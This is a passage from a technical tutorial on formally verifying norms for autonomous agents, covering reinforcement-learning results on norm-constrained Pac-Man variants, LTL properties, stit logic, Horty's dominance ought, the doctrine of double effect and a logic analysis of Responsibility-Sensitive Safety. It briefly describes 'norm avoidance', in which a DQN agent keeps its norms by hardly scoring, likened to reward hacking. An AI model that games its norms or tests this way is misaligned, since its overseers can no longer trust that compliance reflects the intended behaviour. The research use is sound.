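| HungryVegetarian | PPO | 5% | 0.40 | 86% |
| HungryVegetarian | DQN | 17% | 0.21 | 89% |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | PPO | 3% | 1.10 | 90% |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | DQN | 12% | 0.86 | 77% |

PPO came close to the ideal in HungryVegan, although it ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games. Both algorithms also learned the contrary-to-duty norm of giving up a turn after eating a ghost. DQN always complied, and PPO failed to comply about three times in 1,000 games.

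The DQN result for HungryVegan is worse than it looks, because in at least half of the games the player neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points. It broke the hungry norm, by reaching 100 points without having eaten a ghost, in 41% of games, and it ate a ghost in at most 9%. The ghosts probably caught it early in some of the remaining games, but a player can also keep both norms by hardly scoring, because the deadline for eating a ghost then never arrives. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, uses the term "norm avoidance" for an agent learning to game its norms, and likens it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designer did not intend.

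The comparison is also somewhat unfair to DQN, because the search for the HungryVegan penalties used PPO. The search can miss good penalties even for the algorithm it uses. For HungryVegetarian, where it used DQN, another set of penalties cut DQN's violations of the hungry norm by more than half and of the vegetarian norm by three quarters.

Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN on images of the game, still supplying the automaton states separately. DQN learned the vegan, vegetarian and hungry norm sets but none of the three combined ones. They attribute this to the delay between failing to eat a ghost and being penalised for it at 100 points. The connection is hard for the agent to learn when the vegan norm immediately penalises eating ghosts.

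### The car that never leaves the garage

For these experiments, Neufeld and colleagues gave up the strict ranking of norms used in their 2025 method. Their example is a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Driving always risks a collision, which the car can avoid entirely by staying in the garage, so under strict priority it never leaves, no matter how small the risk or how important the journey.

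This objection applies to ranking policies by their expected violations, as the 2025 method does. A rulebook ranks outcomes, and a planner that predicts a single outcome for each route will find many routes with no collision. But this planner ignores small risks, which may be worse than overrating them.

As an alternative, Neufeld and colleagues score each policy. For each norm, they take the fraction of possible violations that the policy avoids and multiply it by a power of a number b. In HungryVegetarian, the multiplier is b² for the hungry norm and b for the vegetarian norm. They add the results to the policy's game score, which is scaled to a maximum of 1. With b = 10, as in the search for penalties, a gain of one percentage point on the hungry norm counts as much as a gain of ten on the vegetarian norm. As b grows, the score approaches a strict ranking.

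Raising b for HungryVegetarian improved compliance with the hungry norm only slightly and made compliance with the vegetarian norm much worse, so a moderate b gave better results overall.

In exchange, the engineer can no longer be sure that the highest norm outweighs all the lower ones combined. A policy that causes slightly more collisions can now be preferred if it breaks sufficiently fewer parking rules. How many parking violations offset a collision depends on b and on how many violations of each norm are possible, and someone has to justify these numbers to the people the car might hit.

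A threshold also lets the car leave the garage. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses thresholded lexicographic Q-learning as one of its two learning methods. This method treats all actions that do well enough on the highest objective as equally good, then compares them on the next. If the public accepts a certain risk of collision per journey, the car can drive whenever its risk stays below that level. Above it, avoiding collisions still takes priority. Someone has to choose the threshold, but it is easier to debate than a value for b.

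### What an engineer can still prove

Once the household has ranked R4 and R5, the engineer can write the ranking into the conditions of the norms. Suppose R4 has priority. Let "due" be true when five steps have passed since a missed dose and the robot has not yet reported it. R4 stays as it is, and R5 becomes:

G((privacy ∧ ¬due) → ¬nurse)

The robot now has to wait as long as possible in case the privacy request ends, and then send the message. Of the four runs at the start, only the one with a single message at step 5 satisfies both formulas.

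If R5 has priority instead, R5 keeps its original formula, and R4 gets an exception for privacy that lasts throughout the period for reporting:

G(missed → (nurse ∨ X nurse ∨ … ∨ X⁵ nurse ∨ (privacy ∧ X privacy ∧ … ∧ X⁵ privacy)))

This allows the robot to send the message at step 6, but also never to send it. If the household wants the nurse to find out eventually, it needs another norm, such as one requiring the robot to report the missed dose within two steps after privacy ends.

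All these formulas are safety properties, so proving them on the over-approximating model N also proves them for M. The engineer must be as cautious in labelling abstract states "due" as in labelling them "cleared" for R1, since both labels excuse the robot.

The claim that the robot chose the least bad policy is different, because it compares what the robot did with what it could have done. Suppose again that privacy always lasts eight steps in M but can end at any time in N. A robot that sends a message at step 5 cannot keep both norms in M. In N, privacy might have ended at step 5, so the robot seems to have broken R5 unnecessarily. Spurious runs can also make a bad choice look unavoidable, as they did for the robot that took the short cut through the bedroom.

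The property that Dennis and colleagues verified is easier to handle, because the alternatives are plans in the agent's own program. If each state records which plans are available and how the ethical policy ranks them, the engineer can write the requirement as "whenever the agent selects a plan, no better plan is available". This is a condition on single states, so it is a safety property. A proof about N holds for M only if N does not omit a better plan that the agent has in M.

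Expected costs describe averages over many runs, as does the statement that PPO broke the hungry norm in 4% of games. An LTL formula is true or false of a single run, so it cannot express a limit on such an average. Low penalties in training therefore do not prove that a robot will comply on any particular day. But an engineer can set a limit for each run, for example that the robot sends at most three messages during privacy requests. Nothing that happens after a fourth message can undo the violation, so this limit is also a safety property, although N then needs a counter for the messages.

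## Norms about who brought something about, and why

Suppose the household wants the front door locked at night and wants the robot to take care of it. "The door is locked" is true however the door came to be locked. But if the nurse locked it on her way out, "the robot sees to it that the door is locked" is false.

Many laws prohibit causing an outcome rather than the outcome itself. Ashton (2020), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, classifies the laws that a learning agent might have to obey, and notes that the law generally prohibits causing death but not death itself. Similarly, the UK's financial regulator forbids trading algorithms from creating or contributing to disorderly markets, which can also arise without the algorithms. Other laws depend on the agent's intent. US rules against "spoofing", for example, forbid traders from placing orders that they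 intend to cancel.

Labelling the robot's own action helps only a little, because the robot may press the lock button when the bolt is broken or when a timer is about to lock the door anyway. To decide whether the robot locked the door, we have to compare what happened with what else could have happened, and a single run doesn't record those alternatives.

### Moments, histories and choices

Stit logic, which philosophers have developed since the 1980s, makes this comparison possible. Its models have three main parts:

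- **Moments** form a tree. Each moment has a single past but may have several possible futures.
- A **history** is one complete branch of the tree, and corresponds to a run. Many histories can pass through the same moment.
- An agent's **choices** at a moment divide the histories through that moment into separate sets. By making a choice, the agent rules out every history outside one of the sets, but it doesn't determine which history inside the set comes about.

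Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, state the two usual constraints on choices. The first is that an agent cannot choose between histories that are still undivided, meaning that they share a later moment. The second is independence of agents, which requires that any combination of available choices, one for each agent, has at least one history in common. An agent therefore cannot block another agent's choice at the same moment, although it can reduce the other's options at later moments.

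Suppose the robot and the nurse each have a remote control for the front door. Each can press the button or wait, and the door locks if at least one of them presses. They choose at the same time, at moment m:

```
    h1          h2          h3          h4
  locked      locked      locked     unlocked
    |           |           |           |
  nurse       nurse       nurse       nurse
 presses      waits      presses      waits
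     \         /             \         /
    robot presses            robot waits
            \                 /
             \               /
                     m
```

The robot's choices are {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}. The nurse's are {h1, h3} and {h2, h4}. Each combination of choices leaves exactly one history, so the two agents are independent.

### Two operators for "sees to it that"

In stit logic, a formula is true or false at a moment on a history, because what an agent does at a moment differs from one history to another. For a statement A:

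- **A is settled**, written □A, if A is true on every history through the moment.
- **The Chellas operator**, [robot]A, is true on a history if A is true on every history in the choice that the robot makes there. The robot's choice guarantees A, whatever the nurse does.
- **The deliberative operator**, [robot dstit: A], is true if [robot]A is true and A is not settled. The choice guarantees A, and A could also have been false.

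The table applies both operators at moment m. "Locked" means that the door is locked at the next moment. "Shut" means that the window is shut, which is true on all four histories.

| History | Locked | [robot]locked | [robot dstit: locked] | [nurse dstit: locked] | [robot]shut | [robot dstit: shut] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | True | True | True | True | True | False |
| h2 | True | True | True | False | True | False |
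| h3 | True | False | False | True | True | False |
| h4 | False | False | False | False | True | False |

On h3 the door is locked, but the robot didn't see to it, because its choice to wait also contains h4. The operators differ in the last two columns. The robot's choice trivially guarantees that the window is shut, so the Chellas operator is true, but nobody would say that the robot shut it.

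Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007) note in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* that we can define either operator from the other with the help of □. The choice between them still matters when we write a norm. If the household only wants the door to be secure, the Chellas operator is better for the robot's duty, because the robot then complies even if the door is certain to be locked anyway. With the deliberative operator, it could not fulfil the duty in that case. For a ban on locking the resident in, the deliberative operator is better, because with the Chellas operator the robot would violate the ban even if the door was going to be locked whatever anyone did.

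Both operators differ from the but-for test that lawyers use for causation, under which an act causes a result only if the result would not have happened without it. On h1 the robot and the nurse each see to it that the door is locked, since either press was enough. But neither press caused this by the but-for test, because the other press would still have locked the door.

Stit logic also expresses ability more exactly than EF ("on some run") does. "The robot can see to it that A" is written ◇[robot]A, where ◇ means "on at least one history through this moment". A car that changes lanes only if it skids lacks this ability, because none of its choices guarantees the lane change.

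This exactness requires guarantees to hold without exception. If the model includes even one history on which the bolt slips after the robot presses the button, pressing doesn't guarantee a locked door, however rarely bolts slip. A duty to see to it that the door is locked might then be impossible to fulfil. Legal standards are less strict and, according to Ashton, often depend on which results of an act were foreseeable. An engineer can restrict the duty to cases where the lock works, or use a logic with probabilities.

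Independence has a further consequence for anyone who writes norms. An agent can never deliberatively see to it that another agent deliberatively sees to something at the same moment. Suppose the robot's choice guaranteed that the nurse sees to it that A:

1. By independence, the robot's choice is compatible with every choice the nurse has.
2. So whichever choice the nurse makes, she sees to it that A, and each of her choices guarantees A.
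3. A is then settled, so the nurse doesn't deliberatively see to it after all.

In a single move, the robot can only see to something that doesn't depend on the nurse's present choice, such as her receiving a message. It therefore can't obey, in one move, a norm that requires it to make her give the resident a tablet.

### The hospital robots

Researchers in machine ethics saw early that stit logic might suit robots, since it has a separate operator for what each agent does. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) aims for a robot that performs only actions it can prove permissible in a logic chosen by people. It uses John Horty's logic, in which an agent ought to see to whatever all its undominated choices guarantee.

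Two robots work the night shift in an intensive care unit. Robot 1 looks after a patient on life support, who is expected to recover. It could disconnect her without authorisation to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. Robot 2 looks after a patient in severe pain, and could delay his expensive medication to save the hospital money. Bringsjord and colleagues rank the four possible outcomes and compare four ethical codes:

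| Life support | Pain medication | Rank of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | On time | Best |
| Continues | Delayed | Second |
| Disconnected | On time | Third |
| Disconnected | Delayed | Worst |

| Code | What Robot 1 ought to do | What Robot 2 ought to do | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | Disconnect life support | – | No |
| J* | Disconnect life support | Delay the medication | No |
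| O | – | Not delay the medication | No |
| O* | Not disconnect life support | Not delay the medication | Yes |

O isn't enough because it puts no duty on Robot 1. Only from O* can a theorem prover derive the best outcome.

The derivation needs one more premise, because a robot may fail to do what it ought to. Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots meet all "stringent" obligations, meaning that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to P, then it sees to P. In Horty's logic, this amounts to assuming that the robots meet all their obligations and so never break the code, although the paper presents it as a weaker assumption. An agent's obligations at a moment don't depend on which choice it makes then. Every choice therefore guarantees that the agent has those obligations, which makes every obligation stringent.

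With this premise, the proof shows that O* leads to the best outcome if the robots obey it. This is useful for comparing codes, but it does not show whether a particular robot's controller obeys. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet handle situations in which somebody has already violated an obligation, and cite Chisholm's puzzle as an example. People will fail in their duties even if robots don't, so a hospital robot would regularly face such situations.

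The example used Athena, an interactive system in which people write proofs and call automated provers. Lyon and van Berkel (2024) report in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* that Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello encoded a proof system for Horty's logic in Athena in 2005. The three used natural deduction, in which a proof makes assumptions and later discharges them, because people find such proofs easier to follow than those of most automated provers. Readers without Athena can repeat the hospital proof in an ordinary first-order prover by treating "ought" and "sees to it that" as functions and adding a predicate that marks theorems.

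### How hard the reasoning is

Athena could check a proof, but the 2005 work did not include a search procedure guaranteed to stop. Whether such a procedure can exist depends on how many agents there are and whether formulas can mention groups. The usual measure is the difficulty of deciding whether some model makes a given formula true, which is what an engineer has to know to tell whether a set of norms is consistent. For stit logic without temporal operators, the results are:

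| What formulas can mention | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A single agent | NP-complete |
| Two or more agents, one at a time | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Any group of agents, with at least three agents in all | Undecidable |

Balbiani and colleagues proved the first two results. With one agent, a formula that is true in some model is also true in one whose size grows at most with the square of the formula's length. With two or more agents, the smallest such model may need exponentially many histories, so a formula of 40 symbols could require about a trillion.

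Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008), in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, proved the third. A group's choice is the combination of its members' choices, so the robot and the nurse may together guarantee a safe lift that neither can guarantee alone. The undecidability comes from groups that contain everyone except one agent. If we fix the choices of all the others, only that agent's choice can vary. With three agents, we can picture the histories at a moment as points in a three-dimensional grid, and the operator for each of these groups ranges over points along one axis. The logic of groups is therefore at least as complex as a logic of such grids that was already known to be undecidable. Herzig and Schwarzentruber also proved that no finite set of ordinary axioms is enough for it.

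An engineer may not need every group. Khaitovich (2023) notes in *Fixing Group STIT* that the logic becomes decidable again if formulas can mention only a suitably small collection of groups. He adds that not every set of agents is a collective, which gives a philosophical reason for the restriction. A norm for the care robot might have to mention the team of robot and nurse, but not the team of nurse and burglar.

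All these results are about finding a model. If the engineer already has a finite model of a single moment, evaluating a formula is easy, because software only has to go through the histories in each choice.

Lyon and van Berkel supplied the missing search procedure for Horty's logic with any finite number of agents. It takes a formula and always stops, either with a proof or with a counter-model, which is a situation that makes the formula false. They describe three uses:

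- **Duty checking:** does a given obligation follow from the facts and the other obligations?
- **Compliance checking:** does a choice the agent is considering comply with its obligations?
- **Joint fulfilment checking:** can the agent, given the facts, still fulfil all its obligations together?

When the answer is no, the counter-model shows the household why a supposed duty doesn't follow. But the procedure covers only individual agents at a single moment, so it cannot express "within five steps" in R4. Lyon and van Berkel also accept that such methods may be too slow for real-time decisions.

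### The doctrine of double effect

Stit operators treat all the outcomes that a choice guarantees in the same way. If a painkiller always stops the resident's pain and makes her drowsy, a robot that gives it to her sees to it that both happen. Many people think it matters morally which of these outcomes the robot was aiming at.

The doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, makes this difference central. It concerns acts with both good and bad effects, and permits such an act if four conditions are met:

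1. The act is permissible in itself, leaving its effects aside.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not a means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to outweigh the bad one.

The doctrine of double effect is often used to explain why many people would divert a runaway trolley away from a group of people and onto a track with one person on it, but would not push somebody in front of the trolley to stop it. In the first case the death is a side effect of saving the group, and in the second it is the means of saving them.

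Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord formalised the doctrine in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017). Their logic combines the event calculus, which describes how events start or end conditions, with operators for what an agent believes, intends and ought to do. A theorem prover checks each clause of the doctrine. In their simulations, diverting the trolley satisfied the doctrine but pushing the person did not.

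Felix Lindner, Robert Mattmüller and Bernhard Nebel apply the doctrine to whole plans in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019). A plan is a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and the engineer assigns moral values to actions and facts. In outline, the two versions compare as follows:

| Clause | Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel |
|---|---|---|
| The act itself | No prohibition on it follows from the agent's norms | No action in the plan has a negative value |
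| Intention | The agent intends a good effect and no bad one | The goal includes something good and nothing bad |
| Means | No bad effect brings about a good one | The plan would still reach its goal without its bad effects |
| Proportion | The total value of the effects exceeds a threshold | The final situation has positive value overall |

The second version needs no separate operator for intention, because the agent intends whatever is in its goal. This makes the clause about means more important. For example, a robot whose goal is a clean floor might sedate the resident so that she won't interrupt the cleaning. The plan satisfies the clause about intention because the goal contains nothing bad. But it fails the clause about means, because if we remove the drowsiness, she interrupts the robot and the floor stays dirty.

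### Two runs with the same labels

Suppose the care robot is allowed to give the resident an approved painkiller, which makes her drowsy for a while. Two robots of this type do the following:

| Step | Labels on the first robot's run | Labels on the second robot's run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pain | Pain |
| 1 | Pain, dose | Pain, dose |
| 2 | Drowsy | Drowsy |
| 3 | Drowsy, clean floor | Drowsy, clean floor |
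| 4 and after | Clean floor | Clean floor |

The first robot gives the dose to stop the pain, and cleans the floor afterwards because it has nothing else to do. The second gives the dose to keep her out of its way. The doctrine permits the first robot's act and forbids the second's.

Runs with the same labels satisfy the same LTL formulas, so no LTL formula over these labels is true of exactly the permissible runs. A monitor that reads only these labels cannot always distinguish permissible runs from impermissible ones either, however long it operates. The stit operators don't help, because both robots may have had exactly the same choices with the same outcomes.

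The robots may still behave differently in other situations. If a second painkiller worked equally well without causing drowsiness, we would expect the first robot to choose it and the second to avoid it. An engineer can look for bad intentions by testing what a robot does when its possible aims call for different actions. This method compares several runs, and it works only if the tests include such a situation.

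An agent's beliefs can also distinguish runs that are otherwise identical. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen borrow a case from the film *The Verdict*. An anaesthetic is deadly for patients who have eaten in the last eight hours. A patient has eaten an hour before admission, but a mistake in his chart leads the anaesthetist to believe that his stomach is empty. She gives him the anaesthetic and he dies. She caused his death, but her justified belief excuses her. A colleague who gave the same injection knowing about the meal would have no excuse, although both runs would have the same labels for the meal, the injection and the death.

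One extension of stit logic adds operators for knowledge and belief. An agent fully believes something if she gives it a probability of 1. The logic has separate operators for what an agent ought to do given the facts, given what she knows and given what she believes. Under the last, she ought to choose among the actions with the highest expected value according to her own probabilities.

### Intention as a label

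One reply is that the runs had too few labels. If we add the label "aims at drowsiness", it appears at step 1 of the second robot's run but not in the first robot's run. The norm then becomes G(dose → ¬aims at drowsiness), which is a safety property like the formula for R1. Norms about beliefs can be handled in the same way.

The reply is logically correct, but it assumes that the robot has an intention and that the engineer can identify it. This assumption is most plausible for the agents that Dennis and colleagues verify, whose programs contain explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The label can copy the goal for which the program selected its current plan. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord likewise say that their method can check systems of any design, as long as they expose the few parameters it needs.

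Reinforcement learning agents have no list of goals. Ashton suggests that an agent directly intends a state if its action causes the state and it desires the state, and that we can infer its desires from its value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. Both robots may assign a high value to the state after the dose, in which she is drowsy and has no pain, the first because the pain is gone and the second because nobody will interrupt it. So we have to compare two states that differ only in the drowsiness. If the second robot values "drowsy, no pain" more than "awake, no pain", this is evidence that it wants her drowsy.

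Legal intent also comes in degrees. Murder requires at least that the killer foresaw the death as a side effect, while recklessness and negligence depend on which results were foreseeable. Ashton points out that tests of what the agent itself foresaw are hard to apply to model-free agents, which learn which actions are rewarded without predicting their results. A test based on what a reasonable observer would foresee avoids this problem, because it needs only an accurate model of the world. But the engineer then has to judge how probable a result must be to count as foreseeable.

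A proof about what a robot aims at is worthless if the robot's recorded goals don't guide its actions. A designer could write "relieve pain" into the robot's list of goals and let an unrelated part of the program decide when to give the dose. The model checker would still confirm that the robot never aims at drowsiness, because drowsiness is not on the list. Before relying on the recorded goal, the engineer therefore has to show that changing it would change what the robot does.

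### What carries over from a simplified model

The Chellas operator quantifies over all outcomes of a choice, so it carries over from an over-approximating model N to the detailed model M if N keeps the robot's choices. N keeps them if every transition in M under a choice of the robot has a matching transition in N, between the corresponding abstract states and under the same choice. If the door is locked in every outcome of pressing the button in N, it is also locked in every outcome in M, because each outcome in M corresponds to one in N.

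A model that records transitions but not choices can mislead the engineer. Suppose the bolt sometimes slips, so pressing can leave the door locked or unlocked. If the engineer treats these two transitions as two choices, the robot seems able to choose whether the bolt slips, and so to guarantee a locked door.

The deliberative operator also requires a history on which the door is not locked. Because this is an existential claim, N may satisfy it with a history that cannot actually occur. The table gives two situations in which the robot is the only agent. In the first, N leaves out the timer. In the second, N merges a sound bolt with a worn one that sometimes slips.

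| Situation in M | Robot's choice | Outcomes in M | Outcomes in N |
|---|---|---|---|
| A timer is about to lock the door | Press | Locked | Locked |
| A timer is about to lock the door | Wait | Locked | Locked, unlocked |
| The bolt is sound | Press | Locked | Locked, unlocked |
| The bolt is sound | Wait | Unlocked | Unlocked |

Suppose the robot presses in both situations. In the first, it deliberatively sees to it in N that the door is locked, but not in M, where the door was going to be locked anyway. Judging by N would therefore give the robot credit it doesn't deserve. In the second, it deliberatively sees to it in M that the door is locked, but not in N, because N contains a spurious outcome in which the bolt slips. If the resident is behind the door, judging by N would clear the robot even though it locked her in.

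The second error is more serious for verification. "The robot never sees to it that the resident is locked in" can be true on N and false on M, so proving this ban on N does not show that it holds on M. Checking a duty to see to something is safer, at least with the Chellas operator.

But-for causation has the same weakness, because it compares the actual run with one where the robot acts differently. In the first situation, N contains a run where the robot waits and the door stays unlocked, which makes the press seem to have mattered. If we instead require the door to stay unlocked on every run where the robot waits, a spurious run with a locked door can make us miss a real cause.

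An engineer can use N to prove that the robot obeys a stricter ban, which forbids any choice that might lock the resident in. Every possible outcome in M is also possible in N, so a robot that obeys this ban in N obeys it in M. The ban also rules out harmless choices whose bad outcomes are possible only in N. If this is too strict, the engineer can make N more detailed, or use must transitions to show that an alternative exists in M.

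Intentions are easier to handle, provided that the labels are right. The robot's current goal is usually a small part of its program, so N can keep it exactly, and if "the robot never gives a dose in order to make her drowsy" holds in N, it also holds in M. The clause about means takes more work, because checking it requires finding out whether the plan would still reach its goal if the bad effects were removed, which depends on the runs of an altered version of M. To prove the clause on a simplified model, the engineer has to make the same alteration to N and check that the altered N still over-approximates the altered M.

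## Obligation as the best available choice

The stit operators describe what an agent's choice guarantees, but not which choice the agent ought to make. In his 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic*, John Horty determines what the agent ought to do by comparing choices according to how good their outcomes are. According to Lyon and van Berkel, researchers have studied his logic more extensively than any other deontic stit logic. The proof about the hospital robots uses this logic.

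### Dominance

Each history has a value, a number that is the same for all agents. The rest of the theory is three definitions:

- One choice **dominates** another if, whatever the other agents do, every outcome of the first is at least as good as every outcome of the second, and the reverse is not also true.
- A choice is **optimal** if no other choice dominates it.
- An agent **ought to see to it that A** if all its optimal choices guarantee A.

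An obligation in this sense is a dominance ought. The robot and the nurse each have a remote control for the front door, which locks if at least one of them presses. Suppose a locked door is worth 6, and a press by the nurse adds 4 because she checks the windows first.

| | Nurse presses | Nurse waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot presses | 10 | 6 |
| Robot waits | 10 | 0 |

If the nurse presses, the robot's choices are equally good, but if she waits, it is better by 6 for the robot to press. Pressing therefore dominates waiting and is the robot's only optimal choice. It guarantees a locked door, so the robot ought to see to it that the door is locked.

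We have to compare the choices column by column. If we pooled the outcomes in each row, neither choice would dominate, because the worst outcome of pressing (6) is below the best outcome of waiting (10).

Now suppose that pressing drains the robot's battery slightly, which lowers both values in the first row by 1, to 9 and 5. Waiting is now better if the nurse presses, and pressing is better if she doesn't, so both choices are optimal. Waiting doesn't guarantee a locked door, so the robot no longer has a duty to lock it. A loss of 1 has removed a duty that protects something worth 6, because dominance doesn't depend on how likely the nurse is to press.

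If an agent has finitely many choices, at least one is optimal, so the agent never has a duty it cannot fulfil, or one duty to see to A and another to see to its opposite. A conflict like the one between R4 and R5 therefore can't appear as two opposing duties in this logic; whoever assigned the values has already settled it, perhaps without noticing.

Permission here is weak permission, so the agent may see to A if at least one optimal choice leaves A possible. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe this as the agent being able to ensure A without violating any obligation, but their definition doesn't require any choice to ensure A.

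### After a bad choice

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, introduce the logic with the example of a car behind a slower one. Overtaking risks a head-on collision, so every history in which the car stays in its lane has a higher value than those in which it overtakes, and the car ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, the best remaining histories are those in which it gets back into its lane, so it now ought to do that. This second duty is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and it follows from the same values as the first.

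Values can also make a duty disappear. Suppose I ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) prove that if I choose optimally today, and my choice rules out a visit today, then tomorrow I ought to visit. This duty is trivial, because an optimal choice today guarantees a visit on one of the two days, so by tomorrow every remaining history includes a visit. If I choose badly today instead, I may have no duty to visit tomorrow even though I still could, because something else may then have a higher value.

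### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, a division of Intel, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that would lead to zero accidents if every car followed them. Mobileye stated the physics in equations but the rules in English:

1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right-of-way is given, not taken.
4. Be careful in areas with limited visibility.
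5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.
6. You do not have to wait for ever for a perfect gap before changing lanes.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas extracted the sixth rule from Mobileye's explanatory text. They expressed four of the rules in Horty's logic and left out rules 4 and 5 as too vague.

Even the first rule has two readings. "The car ought to see to it that it hits nobody from behind" stops being true when a collision is inevitable, because no choice the car makes can prevent it. "The car ought to see to it that it does not deliberately bring about such a collision" remains true in that case, and the car fulfils it trivially. The second reading is also more useful over long periods, since a car can rarely guarantee at one moment that it will never hit anyone.

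The third rule was harder to formalize. The first version said that a car ought to see to it that it doesn't proceed unless all others have given way, which is equivalent to "either it doesn't proceed, or all others give way". If a car is sliding on a wet road and can't help proceeding, its duty becomes to make everyone else give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider this unreasonable and replace the formula with "always, if the car has not received right-of-way, it does not proceed". But this is equivalent to "always, either it does not proceed or it has received right-of-way", so the sliding car again has a duty to see to it that it has right-of-way. The problem comes from the dominance ought itself, because a duty to ensure one of two things becomes a duty to ensure the second whenever the first is impossible.

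The sixth rule is treated as a permission. Driving conservatively means waiting for the other car to give way before moving into the gap, and an assertive driver is permitted not to wait.

Their main criticism concerns accidents between other cars. RSS makes a car responsible only for accidents in which it is itself involved. Yet a driver who brakes repeatedly may cause the car behind to do the same, and a third car may then run into the second. Let A be such an accident, which our car can bring about or not. To refrain from bringing about A is to see to it, deliberately, that one doesn't bring it about. According to Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, RSS allows a car not to refrain, even when it could. The logic then leads to an awkward result:

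1. The car deliberately doesn't refrain from bringing about A.
2. Some choice of the car would count as refraining, since otherwise its failure to refrain would not be deliberate. So the car has at least one choice that brings about A.
3. Given that such a choice exists, every choice that doesn't bring about A counts as refraining.
4. The car isn't refraining, so its actual choice brings about A.

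RSS therefore permits a car to facilitate an accident between others. The derivation shows a gap in the rules, but "facilitate" is a loose translation. The operator applies only if the car's choice guarantees the accident, and a driver who brakes repeatedly usually does not guarantee one, because the drivers behind may react in time. A rule against contributing to accidents would need a weaker notion of causation.

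### Checking whether a system has an obligation

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote a model checker for these obligations. Its input is a transition system in which every transition has an action and a numerical weight, along with a rule that turns the weights on a run into the run's value. The value might be the smallest weight, such as the shortest time to a collision, or a sum in which later weights count for less. To test whether the agent ought to see to A in a given state, the algorithm does the following:

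1. For each action available there, build a system whose runs are exactly those that begin with that action.
2. Compute the lowest and highest values of those runs.
3. Discard an action if the lowest value of some other action is above its highest value.
4. Use an ordinary model checker to test whether A is true of every run that begins with a remaining action. If so, the obligation exists.

The algorithm's running time grows linearly with the size of the system and exponentially with the length of the formula. A condition on the obligation increases the running time, because the algorithm has to unroll the system for as many steps as the condition covers. With three transitions from each state and a condition about the next ten steps, the algorithm has to consider 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ten-step paths.

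The algorithm compares whole ranges instead of going column by column. In the first door example, pressing has the range 6 to 10 and waiting 0 to 10. The ranges overlap, so the algorithm keeps both actions and misses the robot's duty to lock the door.

A positive answer means that the system has the obligation, whether or not it meets it. The algorithm uses the available actions and their values, not the controller's choice among them, so a controller that always takes the worst action has the same duties as one that always takes the best. To find out whether the robot complies, an engineer has to check separately that A is true of the runs the controller produces. If A is a safety property, so is compliance with the duty at that state. But the obligation is not a property of runs, because two systems can produce the same run and have different duties.

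### A highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the checker on a published controller for a car that merges onto a highway, cruises and exits. In their model, a reckless driver can hit the car in almost every state. They first confirmed three claims about the car's mission: it can get onto the highway, it can reach the exit lane within four steps, and it has at least one possible future without a collision.

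The car has a duty to avoid collisions permanently only in the state where it has given up on entering. In the other states, none of its actions guarantees that nobody will hit it, so avoiding collisions is a task for the drivers as a group. Adding the condition "given that no collision ever happens" doesn't change this result, because the condition affects which actions are optimal, but those actions must still guarantee the result on all their histories.

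They then revised the model so that a collision happens only if the car refuses to yield and the other driver is aggressive, and gave yielding a high weight. Finally, they changed some weights to make refusing to yield optimal. At the entry to the highway, the checker gave these answers:

| Claim | Original model | Revised model | Revised model, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ought to avoid a collision at the next step | False | True | False |
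| The car may drive assertively | True | False | True |
| The car may drive aggressively | False | False | True |

The first "true" for assertive driving means little. In the original model, every run from that state was conservative, so the car could not deliberately choose to be conservative, and the permission would have held with any weights.

The revised model also created a problem for an ambulance that sometimes has to leave the highway early. The car in the original model had permission to reach the exit lane within four steps. In the revised model, a car that merged courteously lost this permission at one point on the highway, because the weights made it optimal to keep cruising.

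### Expected values

Assigning a probability to the nurse's action can restore the robot's duty to lock the door, which a small battery drain had removed. If the nurse presses with probability 0.5, pressing is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7 to the robot and waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the robot ought to lock the door. If she presses with probability 0.9, pressing is worth 8.6 and waiting 9, so the duty disappears. The duty holds only when the probability that she presses is below five sixths.

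*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses a logic of this kind, Expected Act Utilitarianism, for Markov decision processes. The value of a choice is the probability-weighted average of the values of the situations it can lead to, assuming that the agent chooses optimally in those situations. An agent ought to see to it that something is true if every choice with the highest expected value guarantees it.

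*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) also derives obligations from expected value and applies the idea to the Miners' Puzzle. In the usual version, ten miners are all in one of two shafts, we don't know which, and water is rising. If we block the shaft they are in, all ten survive, and if we block the other, all ten die. If we block neither, nine survive. No option dominates another, so the dominance ought doesn't require us to leave both shafts open. The expected-value ought does require it if the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, because blocking one shaft then saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine.

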